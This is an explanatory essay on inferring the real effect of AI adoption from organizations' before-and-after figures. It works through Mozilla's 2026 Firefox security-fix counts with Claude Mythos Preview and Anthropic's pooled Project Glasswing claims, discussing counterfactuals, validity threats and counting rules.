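# Inferring the real-world uplift of AI from organizations' before-and-after figures

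## What a before-and-after figure measures

Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence often report the result as two numbers, one from before adoption and one from after. A software company might count the code its engineers merge each week, and a help desk might count closed tickets. These reports are easy to produce because the records already exist, and they cover real work at a scale that few experiments reach. But they are hard to interpret, because the two numbers come from different periods and an organization rarely changes only one thing at a time.

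Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that developers of the Firefox web browser shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Most of the April bugs came from a search with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Fixes rose roughly seventeenfold, and the model may have made Mozilla close to seventeen times better at finding security bugs. The figures alone can't establish that, because nobody knows how many bugs Mozilla would have fixed that April without the model.

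### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is the difference between an organization's outcome when it uses an AI system and what that outcome would have been in the same period without it. The outcome without the system is called the counterfactual. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define a causal effect in the same way in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, they see the central task of causal research as building a reasonable approximation to it.

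The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate public programs, puts the definition into a formula:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Here α is the impact, Y is the outcome, and P equals 1 with the program and 0 without it. Both terms refer to the same unit at the same moment. A before-and-after comparison replaces the second term with an older value of Y, and adding and subtracting the counterfactual reveals the cost of that replacement:

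(after, with AI) − (before, without AI)
= [(after, with AI) − (after, without AI)] + [(after, without AI) − (before, without AI)]
= uplift + everything else that changed

A before-and-after figure equals the AI system's uplift only if the organization's results would otherwise have stayed the same. The change that would have happened anyway can even be larger than the system's effect and in the opposite direction. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, give the example of an organization whose results were already improving before it deployed an AI system. In an invented case with numbers, a help desk closes 100, 110, 120 and 130 tickets in four successive months, adopts an AI system, and closes 135 and 140 in the next two. The monthly average rises from 115 to 137.5, an apparent gain of 22.5. If the old trend had continued, the help desk would have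 closed 140 and 150 tickets in the last two months, an average of 145. On that assumption, the uplift is −7.5 tickets a month, so the system slowed the help desk down despite the apparent gain.

The before-and-after design can still be useful where other influences are shut out. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, by Campbell and Stanley, introduces it as a "bad example" for research on teaching but accepts it for much of physical science, where a laboratory can provide that isolation. In software, running two search tools on the same frozen copy of a program isolates the program about as well as a physicist isolates a sample. A company going about its business is far less isolated. *Non-experimental Methods*, a set of World Bank training slides by Uckat, accordingly lists before-and-after comparisons among the "problematic counterfactuals".

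The definition also depends on what counts as the AI system. Shadish and colleagues discuss phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that damages the brain unless an infant gets a special diet. A researcher can name the gene, the missing enzyme or the diet as the cause, and each choice implies a different counterfactual. Similarly, "without the AI system" could mean with last year's model instead of this one, without any model, or without the whole program, including the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its results. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better harness techniques, so these three counterfactuals could give quite different uplifts for the same 423 fixes.

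In AI safety, "uplift" often refers to the help a model might give someone who wants to do harm, for instance with a biological weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting uses among AI organizations and prefers the neutral "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since uplift as defined above can be zero or negative, as it was at the help desk.

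### Four claims that a single figure gets used for

People cite figures like Firefox's in support of at least four different claims:

1. The AI system can do a thing at all, such as find a serious flaw in a mature browser.
2. It does that thing better than earlier tools did.
3. It changed the organization's output, here the number of flaws fixed in a month.
4. It improved the final outcome, here fewer successful attacks on people who use the browser.

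One verified example can show that an AI system is able to do something. Mozilla has published a sample of its bug reports, including a 15-year-old flaw in the code for a minor HTML element and a 20-year-old flaw in the code that handles XSLT, a language for transforming documents. The harness writes and runs test cases that trigger such flaws, and an engineer can run them to check whether the browser misbehaves. This is capability evidence, as distinct from evidence of what the system's deployment changed. Mozilla picked the sample by hand, in a way it calls "somewhat arbitrary", but selective reporting doesn't weaken a claim that something is possible, as long as the example is real. Readers can learn little from such examples about how often the system succeeds, at what cost or with how much human guidance.

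The same sample also gives some evidence for the second claim, but it is weaker. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and wait for a crash, had missed one of the flaws for years. That shows a gap in what fuzzing had covered, but not whether the AI system finds more flaws for the same money, or how many flaws a fuzzer would catch that the AI system misses. The counterfactual for this claim is the older tool working on the same code with the same budget. A researcher can arrange that comparison, so this claim is the easiest of the remaining three to test.

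For the third claim, the counterfactual is Mozilla in April 2026 without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Campbell and Stanley argue that scientific evidence always involves at least one comparison, and that a single case observed once, after the treatment, has almost no scientific value. A before-and-after figure is better than that because the earlier months of 2025 provide a comparison. Whether it is good enough depends on the size of the second bracket.

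The fourth claim is even further from what the figure measures. The World Bank handbook recommends laying out a results chain, which runs from a program's activities through its immediate outputs to its final outcomes. In its example of a new mathematics curriculum, the trained teachers and delivered textbooks are outputs, and the graduates' employment and earnings are final outcomes. Security fixes are outputs, like the textbooks. Mozilla explains that a single flaw, even one with its highest severity ratings, usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker has to combine several to get through the browser's layers of defense. It also generally doesn't build working attacks to see which flaws are exploitable in practice. Each of the 423 flaws counts equally, whether an attacker might have used it next month or it might have gone unnoticed for another 15 years. Wilder and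 Zhou make a similar complaint about health projects that measure how much people engage with messages because their health is harder to measure, and ask researchers to state what evidence connects the convenient measure to people's welfare.

A change in an organization's output may not reflect how good its AI system is. A system that is no better per hour than a fuzzer could still raise output if it were cheap enough to run around the clock. Even a far better system might not raise output if the engineers who check and fix flaws were already working at full capacity.

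### How a vulnerability reaches the published count

That last possibility depends on what happens to a flaw before anyone counts it. The process starts with a search. At Mozilla, many jobs run in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each instructed to look for bugs in one file. A search produces findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities that a person or tool has reported but nobody has yet checked, although a good harness will already have discarded any it couldn't reproduce.

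The next step is triage, in which people, with some automated help, work out whether the finding is real, how serious it is, and whether it is a duplicate (already reported or fixed). Their triage capacity is the number of findings they can triage in a given time. If the maintainers accept the finding as a real security flaw, it becomes a confirmed vulnerability. Then an engineer writes a patch, a colleague reviews it, others test it, and it reaches users in a release.

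The number of flaws a software maker publishes depends on its reporting practices as well as on how many it fixes. Software makers announce many flaws under CVE identifiers, which label entries in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. One identifier can cover many bugs, and Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared identifiers. Mozilla notes that some other browser makers assign no identifiers to flaws they discover themselves. Two browser makers could therefore fix the same number of flaws in a month but have very different totals in the catalog.

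### The count as a product

Because each step passes on only part of what it receives, the published count is a product:

published count = search effort × yield per unit of effort × share true × share not duplicate × share over the reporting threshold × share processed in the period

Search effort might be staff hours, machine time or money. Yield is the number of findings per unit of effort. The share true is the fraction of findings that prove correct when checked. When Mozilla tried older models for code review, false positives were so common that it couldn't scale the work up. The reporting threshold is the written or unwritten rule for what gets reported, accepted and counted. An organization lowers this threshold when it starts counting minor flaws it used to fix quietly. The last share depends on triage capacity, and it can be greater than 1 for a month in which a team clears findings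 left over from earlier months.

A hypothetical company adopts an AI system for finding flaws. Over the same months, it also quadruples its search effort and starts counting minor flaws.

| Factor | Before | After | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort (hours) | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Yield (findings per hour) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Share true | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Share not duplicate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
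| Share over the reporting threshold | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share processed in the period | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Published count | 15 | 144 | 9.6 |

The company can truthfully announce a 9.6-fold rise. An hour of searching, however, produces only twice as many findings as before.

Whether the AI system's contribution was a doubling depends on why the other factors changed. If the company had planned a security drive anyway, so that everything except the yield would have changed without the AI system, the counterfactual count is 72 and the uplift is also 72. But if effort quadrupled because the AI system made searching easier, the extra duplicates came from the extra searching, and only the threshold would have changed without the system, then the counterfactual is 22.5 and the uplift is 121.5, close to the raw difference of 129. The published figures are identical in both cases, so distinguishing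 them requires information about the company's plans and budget, which a before-and-after figure doesn't contain.

Because the factors multiply, the effect of each change also depends on the others. The doubled yield would have added just 15 fixes to the old process, but it adds 72 once the other changes are in place. Shadish and colleagues use a forest fire to make a similar point about causes in general. A lit match starts nothing without dry leaves and oxygen, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the fire the match caused. Similarly, a model that finds flaws needs a harness to run in and engineers to fix what it finds. The question of what would have happened without the model, with the rest still in place, has an answer, but there is generally no way to divide the whole rise between the model and the staff.

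The formula is also a simplification, because its factors affect one another. More searching uses up the easy flaws and lowers the yield. It can also produce more findings than people can check. If the company above could triage only 200 findings a month, it would get through half of its 400, and the count would be about 72, a 4.8-fold rise. A month later, with the backlog cleared, the same AI system would show a much larger rise.

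### Threats to validity

The multipliers describe where a count can grow. Methodologists have a complementary list, developed for schools and government programs, of reasons an outcome might change even if the treatment did nothing. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) names nine threats to internal validity, meaning reasons to doubt that the treatment caused the change. He calls the usual comparison of one year with the next a very weak design, and his example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Five of the threats matter most for reports on AI.

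"History" means other events that happen between the two measurements. Campbell and Stanley describe a 1940 classroom study in which France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda. The news probably changed the students' attitudes more than the propaganda did. In a company that adopts AI, the other event may be a hiring round, a reorganization, or an increase in reports from outside researchers who have started using the same AI tools.

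Maturation is change that comes with time itself. Engineers get better with practice, and an organization may have been improving for years before it adopted the AI system, like the help desk with its rising ticket count.

A change in the measuring instrument is called instrumentation. Campbell and Stanley's example is a grader whose standards drift between the first batch of essays and the second. The same thing happens on a larger scale when an organization switches from counting CVEs to counting bugs, or relaxes its severity rules. Publicity makes this worse. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens question police crime statistics on this ground and quote Campbell's warning that record keeping changes for political reasons once a statistic becomes a public indicator. A company that has told investors how much code its engineers merge has a similar motive to change how it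 counts.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low value to be followed by a more ordinary one. It can inflate a before-and-after figure when managers give the AI system to a team that has just had its worst quarter, because that team would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

Selection, in Campbell's list, refers to differences between the groups being compared. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the standard AI example that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than their colleagues. In a before-and-after figure, the people or projects may differ between the two periods, for example because the company started with the oldest and most error-prone part of its code. Organizations are also more likely to publish their results when they are striking, a bias known as publication selection.

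Campbell argues that another explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible, so a list of threats like this one isn't a reason to dismiss all field evidence. By that standard, some threats to the Firefox figure are weak. Gradual maturation is a poor explanation for a jump to 423, because the monthly count stayed within a narrow range through 2025. Regression to the mean is no better, because the starting months were ordinary. History and instrumentation are harder to rule out without knowing what else happened at Mozilla that spring. Shadish and colleagues remark that insider knowledge is a better guide to such threats than any general list. People who work at an organization know whether a team borrowed staff or changed its rules for what to count, while outsiders can only guess, so the organization's own account of its figure is worth reading closely.

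## One organization's report: Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview

Besides the headline number, Mozilla published monthly figures, a breakdown of the April total by source, and explanations of how its search works and how it counts bugs. This is enough to estimate roughly how much of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, although Mozilla left out some important facts, such as how much searching it did with each model.

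### The monthly series

Mozilla's chart covers fixes from all sources and at all severities, by the month in which they shipped. It ends in April 2026.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | 25 |
| February | 20 | 61 |
| March | 26 | 76 |
| April | 31 | 423 |
| May | 17 | |
| June | 21 | |
| July | 22 | |
| August | 17 | |
| September | 18 | |
| October | 26 | |
| November | 19 | |
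| December | 20 | |

The monthly figures for 2025 add up to 258, a mean of 21.5. The April 2026 figure of 423 was 19.7 times that mean, which Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) rounds to "nearly 20 times". Ordinary variation can't explain the jump, since the highest monthly figure in 2025 was 31.

The size of the rise depends on the baseline. The count had already roughly tripled by February and March, when Mozilla was working with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. April's count is only 5.6 times March's. The chart also dates each fix by its release, and 271 of the fixes shipped in Firefox 150 on April 21, so Mozilla probably did some of the work on them in March. From February through April, Mozilla shipped an average of 187 fixes a month, or 8.7 times the 2025 mean.

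### How the pipeline works

In Mozilla's early attempts at AI code review, with models such as GPT-4, the model only read the code, so engineers had to check each suspicion themselves. The newer harness, which Mozilla built on top of its fuzzing system, lets the model run code as well. A search goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose a file or function to search, with help from automated signals.
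2. The harness tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model proposes a bug, writes a test case that should trigger it, and runs the test.
4. The harness drops any suspicion that the model can't reproduce.
5. The system compares the remaining findings with known issues and removes duplicates.
6. Engineers triage what is left, write patches and ship them.

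The harness tells the model that there is a bug, which will often be false because many functions don't have one. A model that could only read code might invent a flaw, which an engineer would then have to disprove. With this harness, the model runs a test that rules out most invented flaws.

Many of the bugs Mozilla has described are sandbox escapes. Firefox runs web page code in a "sandboxed" process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break into the privileged parent process. To find these bugs, the model may rewrite the sandboxed part of Firefox, as if an attacker already controlled it, and then try to escape the sandbox. Mozilla reports that these bugs are very hard to find with fuzzers and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

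Mozilla first ran the harness with Opus 4.6 on a small scale, while engineers watched the output and adjusted the prompts. It then connected the search to its normal process for handling security bugs, which took many rounds of changes with the engineers receiving the reports. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could swap it in. Anthropic was restricting the model at the time to selected organizations, many of them in Project Glasswing. An organization that received the model on the same day but had no such pipeline would probably have fixed far fewer bugs that month.

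### Where the 423 fixes came from

Mozilla attributes 271 of the fixes to Mythos Preview and Firefox 150, and 41 to external reports. It found the bugs behind the other 111 internally and says they split roughly into thirds, or about 37 each.

| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
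| Pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| External reports | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

On these figures, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs, or 73%, and the whole pipeline found about 345, or 82%. Security Boulevard credits AI with 271, which leaves out about 74 bugs that the pipeline found.

The other 78 or so fixes came from fuzzing, similar techniques and external reports. These sources all existed in 2025, when Mozilla made 21.5 fixes a month from all sources combined. In April 2026, these sources alone produced 3.6 times that many, so something besides the pipeline must also have changed.

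One candidate explanation is that Mozilla put much more effort into fixing security bugs from every source. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that other teams "may need to reprioritize everything else" to do the same. A team that does this is likely to fix old bugs along with the new ones. FreeBSD's *Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* (2026), a security notice for users of the operating system, lists the tracking numbers for the largest group of bugs in Firefox 150. Mozilla's tracker assigns numbers in sequence, so lower numbers belong to older reports. The twelve reports that Mozilla opened to the public all have numbers above 2,021,000, but at least five bugs in this group have numbers below 2,000,000, and one is as low as 1,536,243. Mozilla had probably known about a few of these for years. Five bugs out of 154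 is a small share, so clearing the backlog explains only a little of the total.

Outsiders using AI are the other possible explanation. Mozilla reports a significant increase in external reports over the preceding months, and its public advisories are consistent with that. The vulnerability tracker Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025111145* (2025) lists 16 entries for the November 2025 Firefox release, and its *SB2025120939* (2025) lists 13 for the December release. Firefox 150 had 38 entries credited to people outside Mozilla's own fuzzing team. Anthropic researchers using Claude reported three of these, and others may have used AI without the advisory mentioning it.

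Both explanations probably apply. More outside reports would explain the 41, while mobilization better explains the 37 or so from fuzzing and other internal techniques.

This matters for the choice of counterfactual. If April without the pipeline would have looked like an average month of 2025, the pipeline added about 400 fixes and multiplied the count by almost 20. If Mozilla would still have shipped the other 78, the pipeline added about 345 and multiplied the count by 5.4. The second assumption lowers the number of extra fixes by about 14%, but it lowers the multiplier by almost three quarters, so anyone applying a result to another organization should be especially careful with the multiplier.

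Even 78 is only a guess at how many bugs would have been fixed without the pipeline. It is too high if the pipeline's findings caused the mobilization, because some of the extra fixes from fuzzing should count toward the pipeline's uplift. It is too low if fuzzers or outsiders would soon have found some of the same bugs, because each bug is credited to whoever finds it first. But to cancel out the pipeline's contribution, these other sources would have had to find another 345 bugs, which seems very unlikely in a month when they found 78.

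### Staff and bounty rules

Mozilla says more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, while others built the pipeline, triaged bugs, tested patches and managed releases. It mentions "long days" but gives no comparable number of contributors for 2025. The extra labor clearly pushed the count up. If engineers moved to security work because the pipeline was producing so many real bugs, their fixes count toward its uplift, but whatever work they dropped or delayed counts against it. The chart doesn't show delayed features.

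Mozilla also changed the rules of its bug bounty, the program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), from March, sets out three relevant changes:

- Researchers must supply a simple, reproducible test case to receive a reward. This should reduce the number of outside reports, especially bad ones. It could still raise the number of fixes, if engineers spend less time on reports that turn out to be wrong.
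- Mozilla's internal tools get seven days to find a bug before an outsider can claim it. Mozilla introduced this window after a rise in duplicates and after some researchers had beaten its tools to a bug. The window mostly moves credit from outsiders to Mozilla without changing the total, though it may also discourage some people from reporting.
- Mozilla reserves its highest reward for attacks that take control of the parent process, and it now assesses graphics bugs as sandboxed. That lowers what some reports earn. It should have little effect on a chart that includes every severity.

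None of these rules seems able to produce a large artificial rise. If anything, the stricter requirements would lower the number of outside reports, which makes the 41 in April more striking. However, the seven-day window makes the split between internal and external discoveries less reliable than the total.

A lower reporting threshold is also a weak explanation for the increase. Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 "sec-high", 80 "sec-moderate" and 11 "sec-low". The sec-high bugs alone were more than eight times the 2025 monthly average for bugs of all severities.

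### One release, several totals

People who looked up Firefox 150 after the announcement could find 271 bugs, 316 bugs, or three vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. All three numbers are correct, but each is a count of something different.

Mozilla's April 2026 advisory for Firefox 150 contains 43 entries, each with its own CVE. Forty describe one flaw each. The other three, which Mozilla calls "rollups", group internally discovered bugs under shared identifiers. They cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. Mythos Preview found 271 of these, and fuzzing, manual inspection and the pipeline's other models found the remaining 45.

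The three CVEs credited to Anthropic are another separate group. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, had sent those bugs to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gives outside reporters an individual CVE for each bug, and it did the same for Anthropic. These three are apparently among the 41 external reports. The Firefox 150 advisory lists 38 individual entries credited to people outside Mozilla's fuzzing team. Mozilla's advisories of April 7 and April 28, 2026 add two and one respectively, which makes 41 if Anthropic's three are counted as external.

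The size of the rise depends heavily on the unit counted. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026) counted 41 CVE entries in Firefox 150 on the day of its release, before Mozilla added two more. That is about three times the 13 and 16 entries in the last two releases of 2025, whereas Mozilla's own chart shows a twentyfold rise. The CVE catalog understates the change in this case because the grouping hides nearly all of what the pipeline found.

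### What "sec-high" means

A sec-high rating means that normal user behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Sec-moderate bugs would be rated sec-high if they didn't require unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Sec-low bugs are annoyances, such as a harmless crash. Mozilla reserves the sec-critical rating for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, and draws no technical distinction between sec-critical and sec-high.

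Security Boulevard describes the 180 sec-high bugs as ones an attacker could exploit just by getting a user to visit a malicious page, which goes further than Mozilla's definition. Mozilla assigns the rating based on symptoms, such as a report from the tool AddressSanitizer that the browser used memory after releasing it. Mozilla assumes, without testing, that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort.

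This is a sensible policy for Mozilla, because engineers could fix several bugs in the week they might spend proving that one is exploitable. Another advantage is that the rating doesn't depend on who found the bug, so 180 sec-high bugs from an AI system are roughly comparable with sec-high bugs from a fuzzer. However, the count doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated 180 ways to attack Firefox users.

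### The comparison with Firefox 148

Two months before Firefox 150, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team searched the browser for bugs with Opus 4.6. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, that work led to 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity bugs, all fixed by Firefox 148. It also found 90 other bugs, many of them minor failures of the kind fuzzers usually find. Comparing 22 with 271 gives a twelvefold improvement from one model to the next.

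The comparison holds quite a lot fixed. Both counts are for the same browser, in versions that shipped eight weeks apart, and the same organization confirmed and rated the bugs. The units also match, since each of the 22 CVEs stands for one bug. The ratio is about the same for high-severity bugs alone, at 180 to 14, or nearly thirteenfold, so the newer search didn't reach its total by adding mostly minor bugs.

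But the two searches differed in several other ways:

- Anthropic's researchers ran the earlier search with their own methods. Mozilla's engineers ran the later one with a harness they had built for Firefox and had spent weeks improving.
- The earlier search began in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages, before spreading to other code. By April Mozilla was running many searches in parallel and had a particular interest in sandbox escapes.
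- Mozilla's account gives neither the computing cost nor the number of runs for either search, so nobody can calculate bugs per dollar or per hour.
- The later search had to work on code from which Anthropic and Mozilla had already removed the bugs they found with Opus 4.6.

The last of these differences put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, and the others probably helped it. The 22 CVEs also understate what Opus 4.6 could do. Mozilla says its own experiments with that model found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and at most 22 of the 61 fixes in February came from Anthropic's search.

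The April breakdown is a somewhat better comparison because it covers different models in the same pipeline. Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 fixes and the other models for about 37, a ratio of about eight to one. The comparison still isn't fair, since Mozilla may have stopped running the older models on most files once it had a better one.

Mozilla doesn't say how much of the change came from better models and how much from the better harness. It does report that a model upgrade improves several steps at once, including finding potential bugs, writing test cases and explaining the problem. As an invented example, if each of those three steps improved by 60%, and a bug had to pass through all of them to get fixed, the number of fixes would roughly quadruple (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). A moderate improvement in a model can therefore produce a large rise in fixes once a good harness is in place. Mythos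 Preview was probably a real advance on Opus 4.6 at this task, but the twelvefold figure is a poor estimate of how large an advance it was.

### Stock and flow

Firefox had accumulated undiscovered bugs for more than 20 years, and developers add new ones each month as they change the code. When a new tool can find bugs that earlier tools missed, its first search draws on the whole backlog and can produce a huge count that later searches can't match. Holley, as quoted by Willison, described the 271 bugs as the result of an "initial evaluation". Mozilla had already written, in its account of the Firefox 148 work, that widely used software probably contains a substantial backlog of now-discoverable bugs.

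A simple model shows what to expect. Let S be the number of bugs that a tool is able to find, p the share of them that it finds in a month, and r the number of new ones that developers add. Then

bugs found this month = p × S
stock next month = (1 − p) × S + r

Suppose S starts at 1,000, p is 0.4 and r is 15. The tool finds 400 bugs in the first month, then 246, 154 and 98. In the long run it finds 15 a month, because it can't keep finding bugs faster than developers create them. A better tool with a p of 0.8 finds 800 in the first month, then 172, 46 and 21. It finds fewer bugs than the first tool in each month from the second to the fourth.

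Multiplying an April figure by twelve therefore wouldn't give an annual rate, and a later fall wouldn't mean that the AI system had become worse. In this model, the long-run count depends on how many bugs developers write and hardly at all on the quality of the tool. However, a new AI system that can find kinds of bugs the old one couldn't would have a new stock of existing bugs to find, and the process would start again.

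Mozilla plans to catch new bugs by scanning each code change as developers submit it. If that works well, many bugs will never reach a release, and the number of published vulnerabilities could fall because the AI system is doing more.

### After April

Mozilla's chart stops in April, and its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), from July, refers only to "hundreds" of vulnerabilities. Mozilla still publishes advisories, but it changed both its release schedule and its counting rule during the year.

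| Release | Date in 2026 | Entries | Internal bugs | Weeks since last major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | April 21 | 43 | Grouped | 4 |
| Firefox 151 | May 19 | 31 | Grouped | 4 |
| Firefox 152 | June 16 | 42 | Grouped | 4 |
| Firefox 153 | July 21 | 63 | Grouped | 5 |
| Firefox 154 | August 18 | 58 | Mostly grouped | 4 |
| Firefox 158 | October 13 | 77 | One entry each | 2 |
| Firefox 159 | October 27 | 167 | One entry each | 2 |
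| Firefox 161 | November 24 | 110 | One entry each | 2 |

From May to August 2026, the individual entries in Mozilla's advisories mostly correspond to outside reports, because Mozilla was still grouping its own discoveries. The May advisory has 28 entries. The July advisory has 60, including three credited to Amy Burnett of OpenAI, and the August advisory has 54, including five from Burnett and a few from Mozilla's own staff. These counts are far above the totals of late 2025, which supports the idea that outsiders were also finding more bugs, but they contain almost no information about how well the pipeline was working.

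Mozilla's advisory *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) announces that, starting with that release, Mozilla will publish a separate entry for every bug instead of grouping its internal discoveries. The counts in headlines such as eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) are therefore not directly comparable with those for earlier releases. Of the first 20 entries in the advisory, nine credit Mozilla, six credit Burnett and five credit other people.

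Mozilla changed Firefox's release schedule twice. It first added optional weekly updates between major releases (*Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*), and Firefox 152 had as many as six. It then moved major releases from a roughly four-week cycle to a two-week one, starting with Firefox 155 on September 1 (*Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026). Weekly updates take some fixes out of the major releases, and a shorter cycle leaves less time for fixes to accumulate before each one. Both changes lower the number of fixes per major release even if Mozilla is fixing bugs as quickly as before.

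Comparing the raw number of entries between Firefox releases can be misleading. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives 167 vulnerabilities for Firefox 159 in October, nearly four times the 43 entries for Firefox 150 in April. But those 43 entries covered about 355 bugs, so the number of bugs fell by about half. Firefox 150 also followed a four-week release cycle and Firefox 159 a two-week one, so the weekly rate hardly changed, from about 89 bugs to 84.

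Fixes per week is the fairest of these measures. Firefox 158, 159 and 161 fixed 354 vulnerabilities in six weeks of development, or 59 a week, not counting smaller updates. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) reports 110 of these for Firefox 161. The comparable rate was about 5 a week in 2025 and 99 in April 2026, so by autumn it had fallen from its peak but was still around twelve times the 2025 level.

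That is a slower decline than the simple stock-and-flow model would suggest for a single thorough search. In May Mozilla wrote that it hadn't yet found all the bugs in the stock, and it was then searching selected files and functions. Newer models may since have found more of the stock, and outsiders were clearly contributing as well. The share of bugs rated high was almost the same in Firefox 159 (108 of 167, or 65%) as in April (66% of 271), which doesn't suggest that people had run out of serious bugs and moved on to trivial ones. The advisories name reporters but usually not their tools, so we can't tell from them how much of the autumn count came from AI.

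Annual totals mix all of these changes. *Mozilla Firefox*, a page on the tracking site stack.watch, listed 929 Firefox vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 189 for all of 2025. This roughly fivefold rise is hard to interpret because the 2026 total counts hundreds of bugs from April as a handful of entries, but counts each bug from October onward separately.

### What outsiders could check

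Press coverage added little independent evidence about the April bugs. heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two years* attributes its figures to a statement by three members of Mozilla's security team, and Security Boulevard also relies on Mozilla's announcement. Heise online questions Mozilla's hope that AI will let defenders find all of a program's flaws, since everyone would have to check their software and ship fixes quickly. It also notes that Google had recently fixed an unusually large number of vulnerabilities in Chrome, which suggests that part of the rise in Firefox fixes reflects an industry-wide trend.

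Readers with the right skills can check the bugs themselves, because Firefox's source code is public. Mozilla opened twelve of its bug reports early, and it normally opens the rest once most users have installed the fixes. An independent team could then check a random sample of the 271, rather than the twelve Mozilla chose, to see how many are distinct, reachable by an attacker and correctly rated. The team could also look up when each bug entered the code, which would show directly how much of April's count came from the old stock.

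### Which claims the case supports

Mythos Preview found 180 Firefox bugs that Mozilla confirmed, rated sec-high and fixed. This is very strong evidence that the model can find serious flaws in a mature browser.

There is good evidence that the pipeline finds some bugs that fuzzers miss, particularly sandbox escapes and logic errors. It is unclear whether it finds more bugs than fuzzers for the same money, or how large Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 is.

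The evidence that the pipeline increased output is also fairly convincing. Mozilla probably shipped around 300 more security fixes in April than it would have without the pipeline, and no other explanation accounts for nearly that many. The increase came from a model, a custom harness and more than 100 people working together, so the twentyfold ratio doesn't measure the effect of the model alone.

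The case provides almost no evidence about whether Firefox users suffered fewer attacks. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and stack.watch's copy shows no Firefox entry added after October 2024. The count for 2025 was therefore already zero and could not show an improvement. Fix counts can also miss real improvements in security. Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness's logs that the model had repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used before. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had closed off the whole route with an earlier change to the browser's design. That change may have protected users better than dozens of individual patches, but it isn't counted among the 423 fixes.

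## Reports pooled from many organizations, and who is missing

Mozilla's results depended on its own harness and staff, so they may not carry over to other software makers. Pooling reports from many organizations helps, because the effects of a hiring round at one company and a slow month at another tend to cancel out. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that all the reports share, and the organizations that publish results are rarely a random sample of those that tried the AI system.

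### Anthropic's figures for its partners

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving Claude Mythos Preview to organizations whose software many others depend on. It started on April 7, 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic published the first pooled results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. "Several" partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

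An outsider needs the count, the baseline, the period and the rule for rating severity to check claims like these. Between them, Anthropic and the two named partners have made only some of this public.

| Claim | Count | Baseline | Period | Severity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities | Rounded minimum | Not public | About a month | Not public |
| "Several" partners over ten times faster | Not public | Not public | Not public | None stated |
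| Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 high or critical | Public | Not public | A few weeks, no exact dates | Not public |
| Palo Alto Networks' release | Public | Public, but approximate | One monthly release | Public score for each advisory |

The total of 10,000, about 200 per partner, has no baseline, so it isn't a before-and-after figure. Anthropic ties only 400 of the 10,000, about 4%, to a named partner, Cloudflare. It is also unclear whether the partners used the same severity scale, or whether people or the model assigned the ratings. That could matter a lot, since in Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, reviewers confirmed only 62% of a sample of the model's high and critical ratings.

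The tenfold claim is the vaguest. "Several" could mean three partners or eight. The bugs could be unchecked findings or confirmed vulnerabilities, and the rate could be per month or per hour of work.

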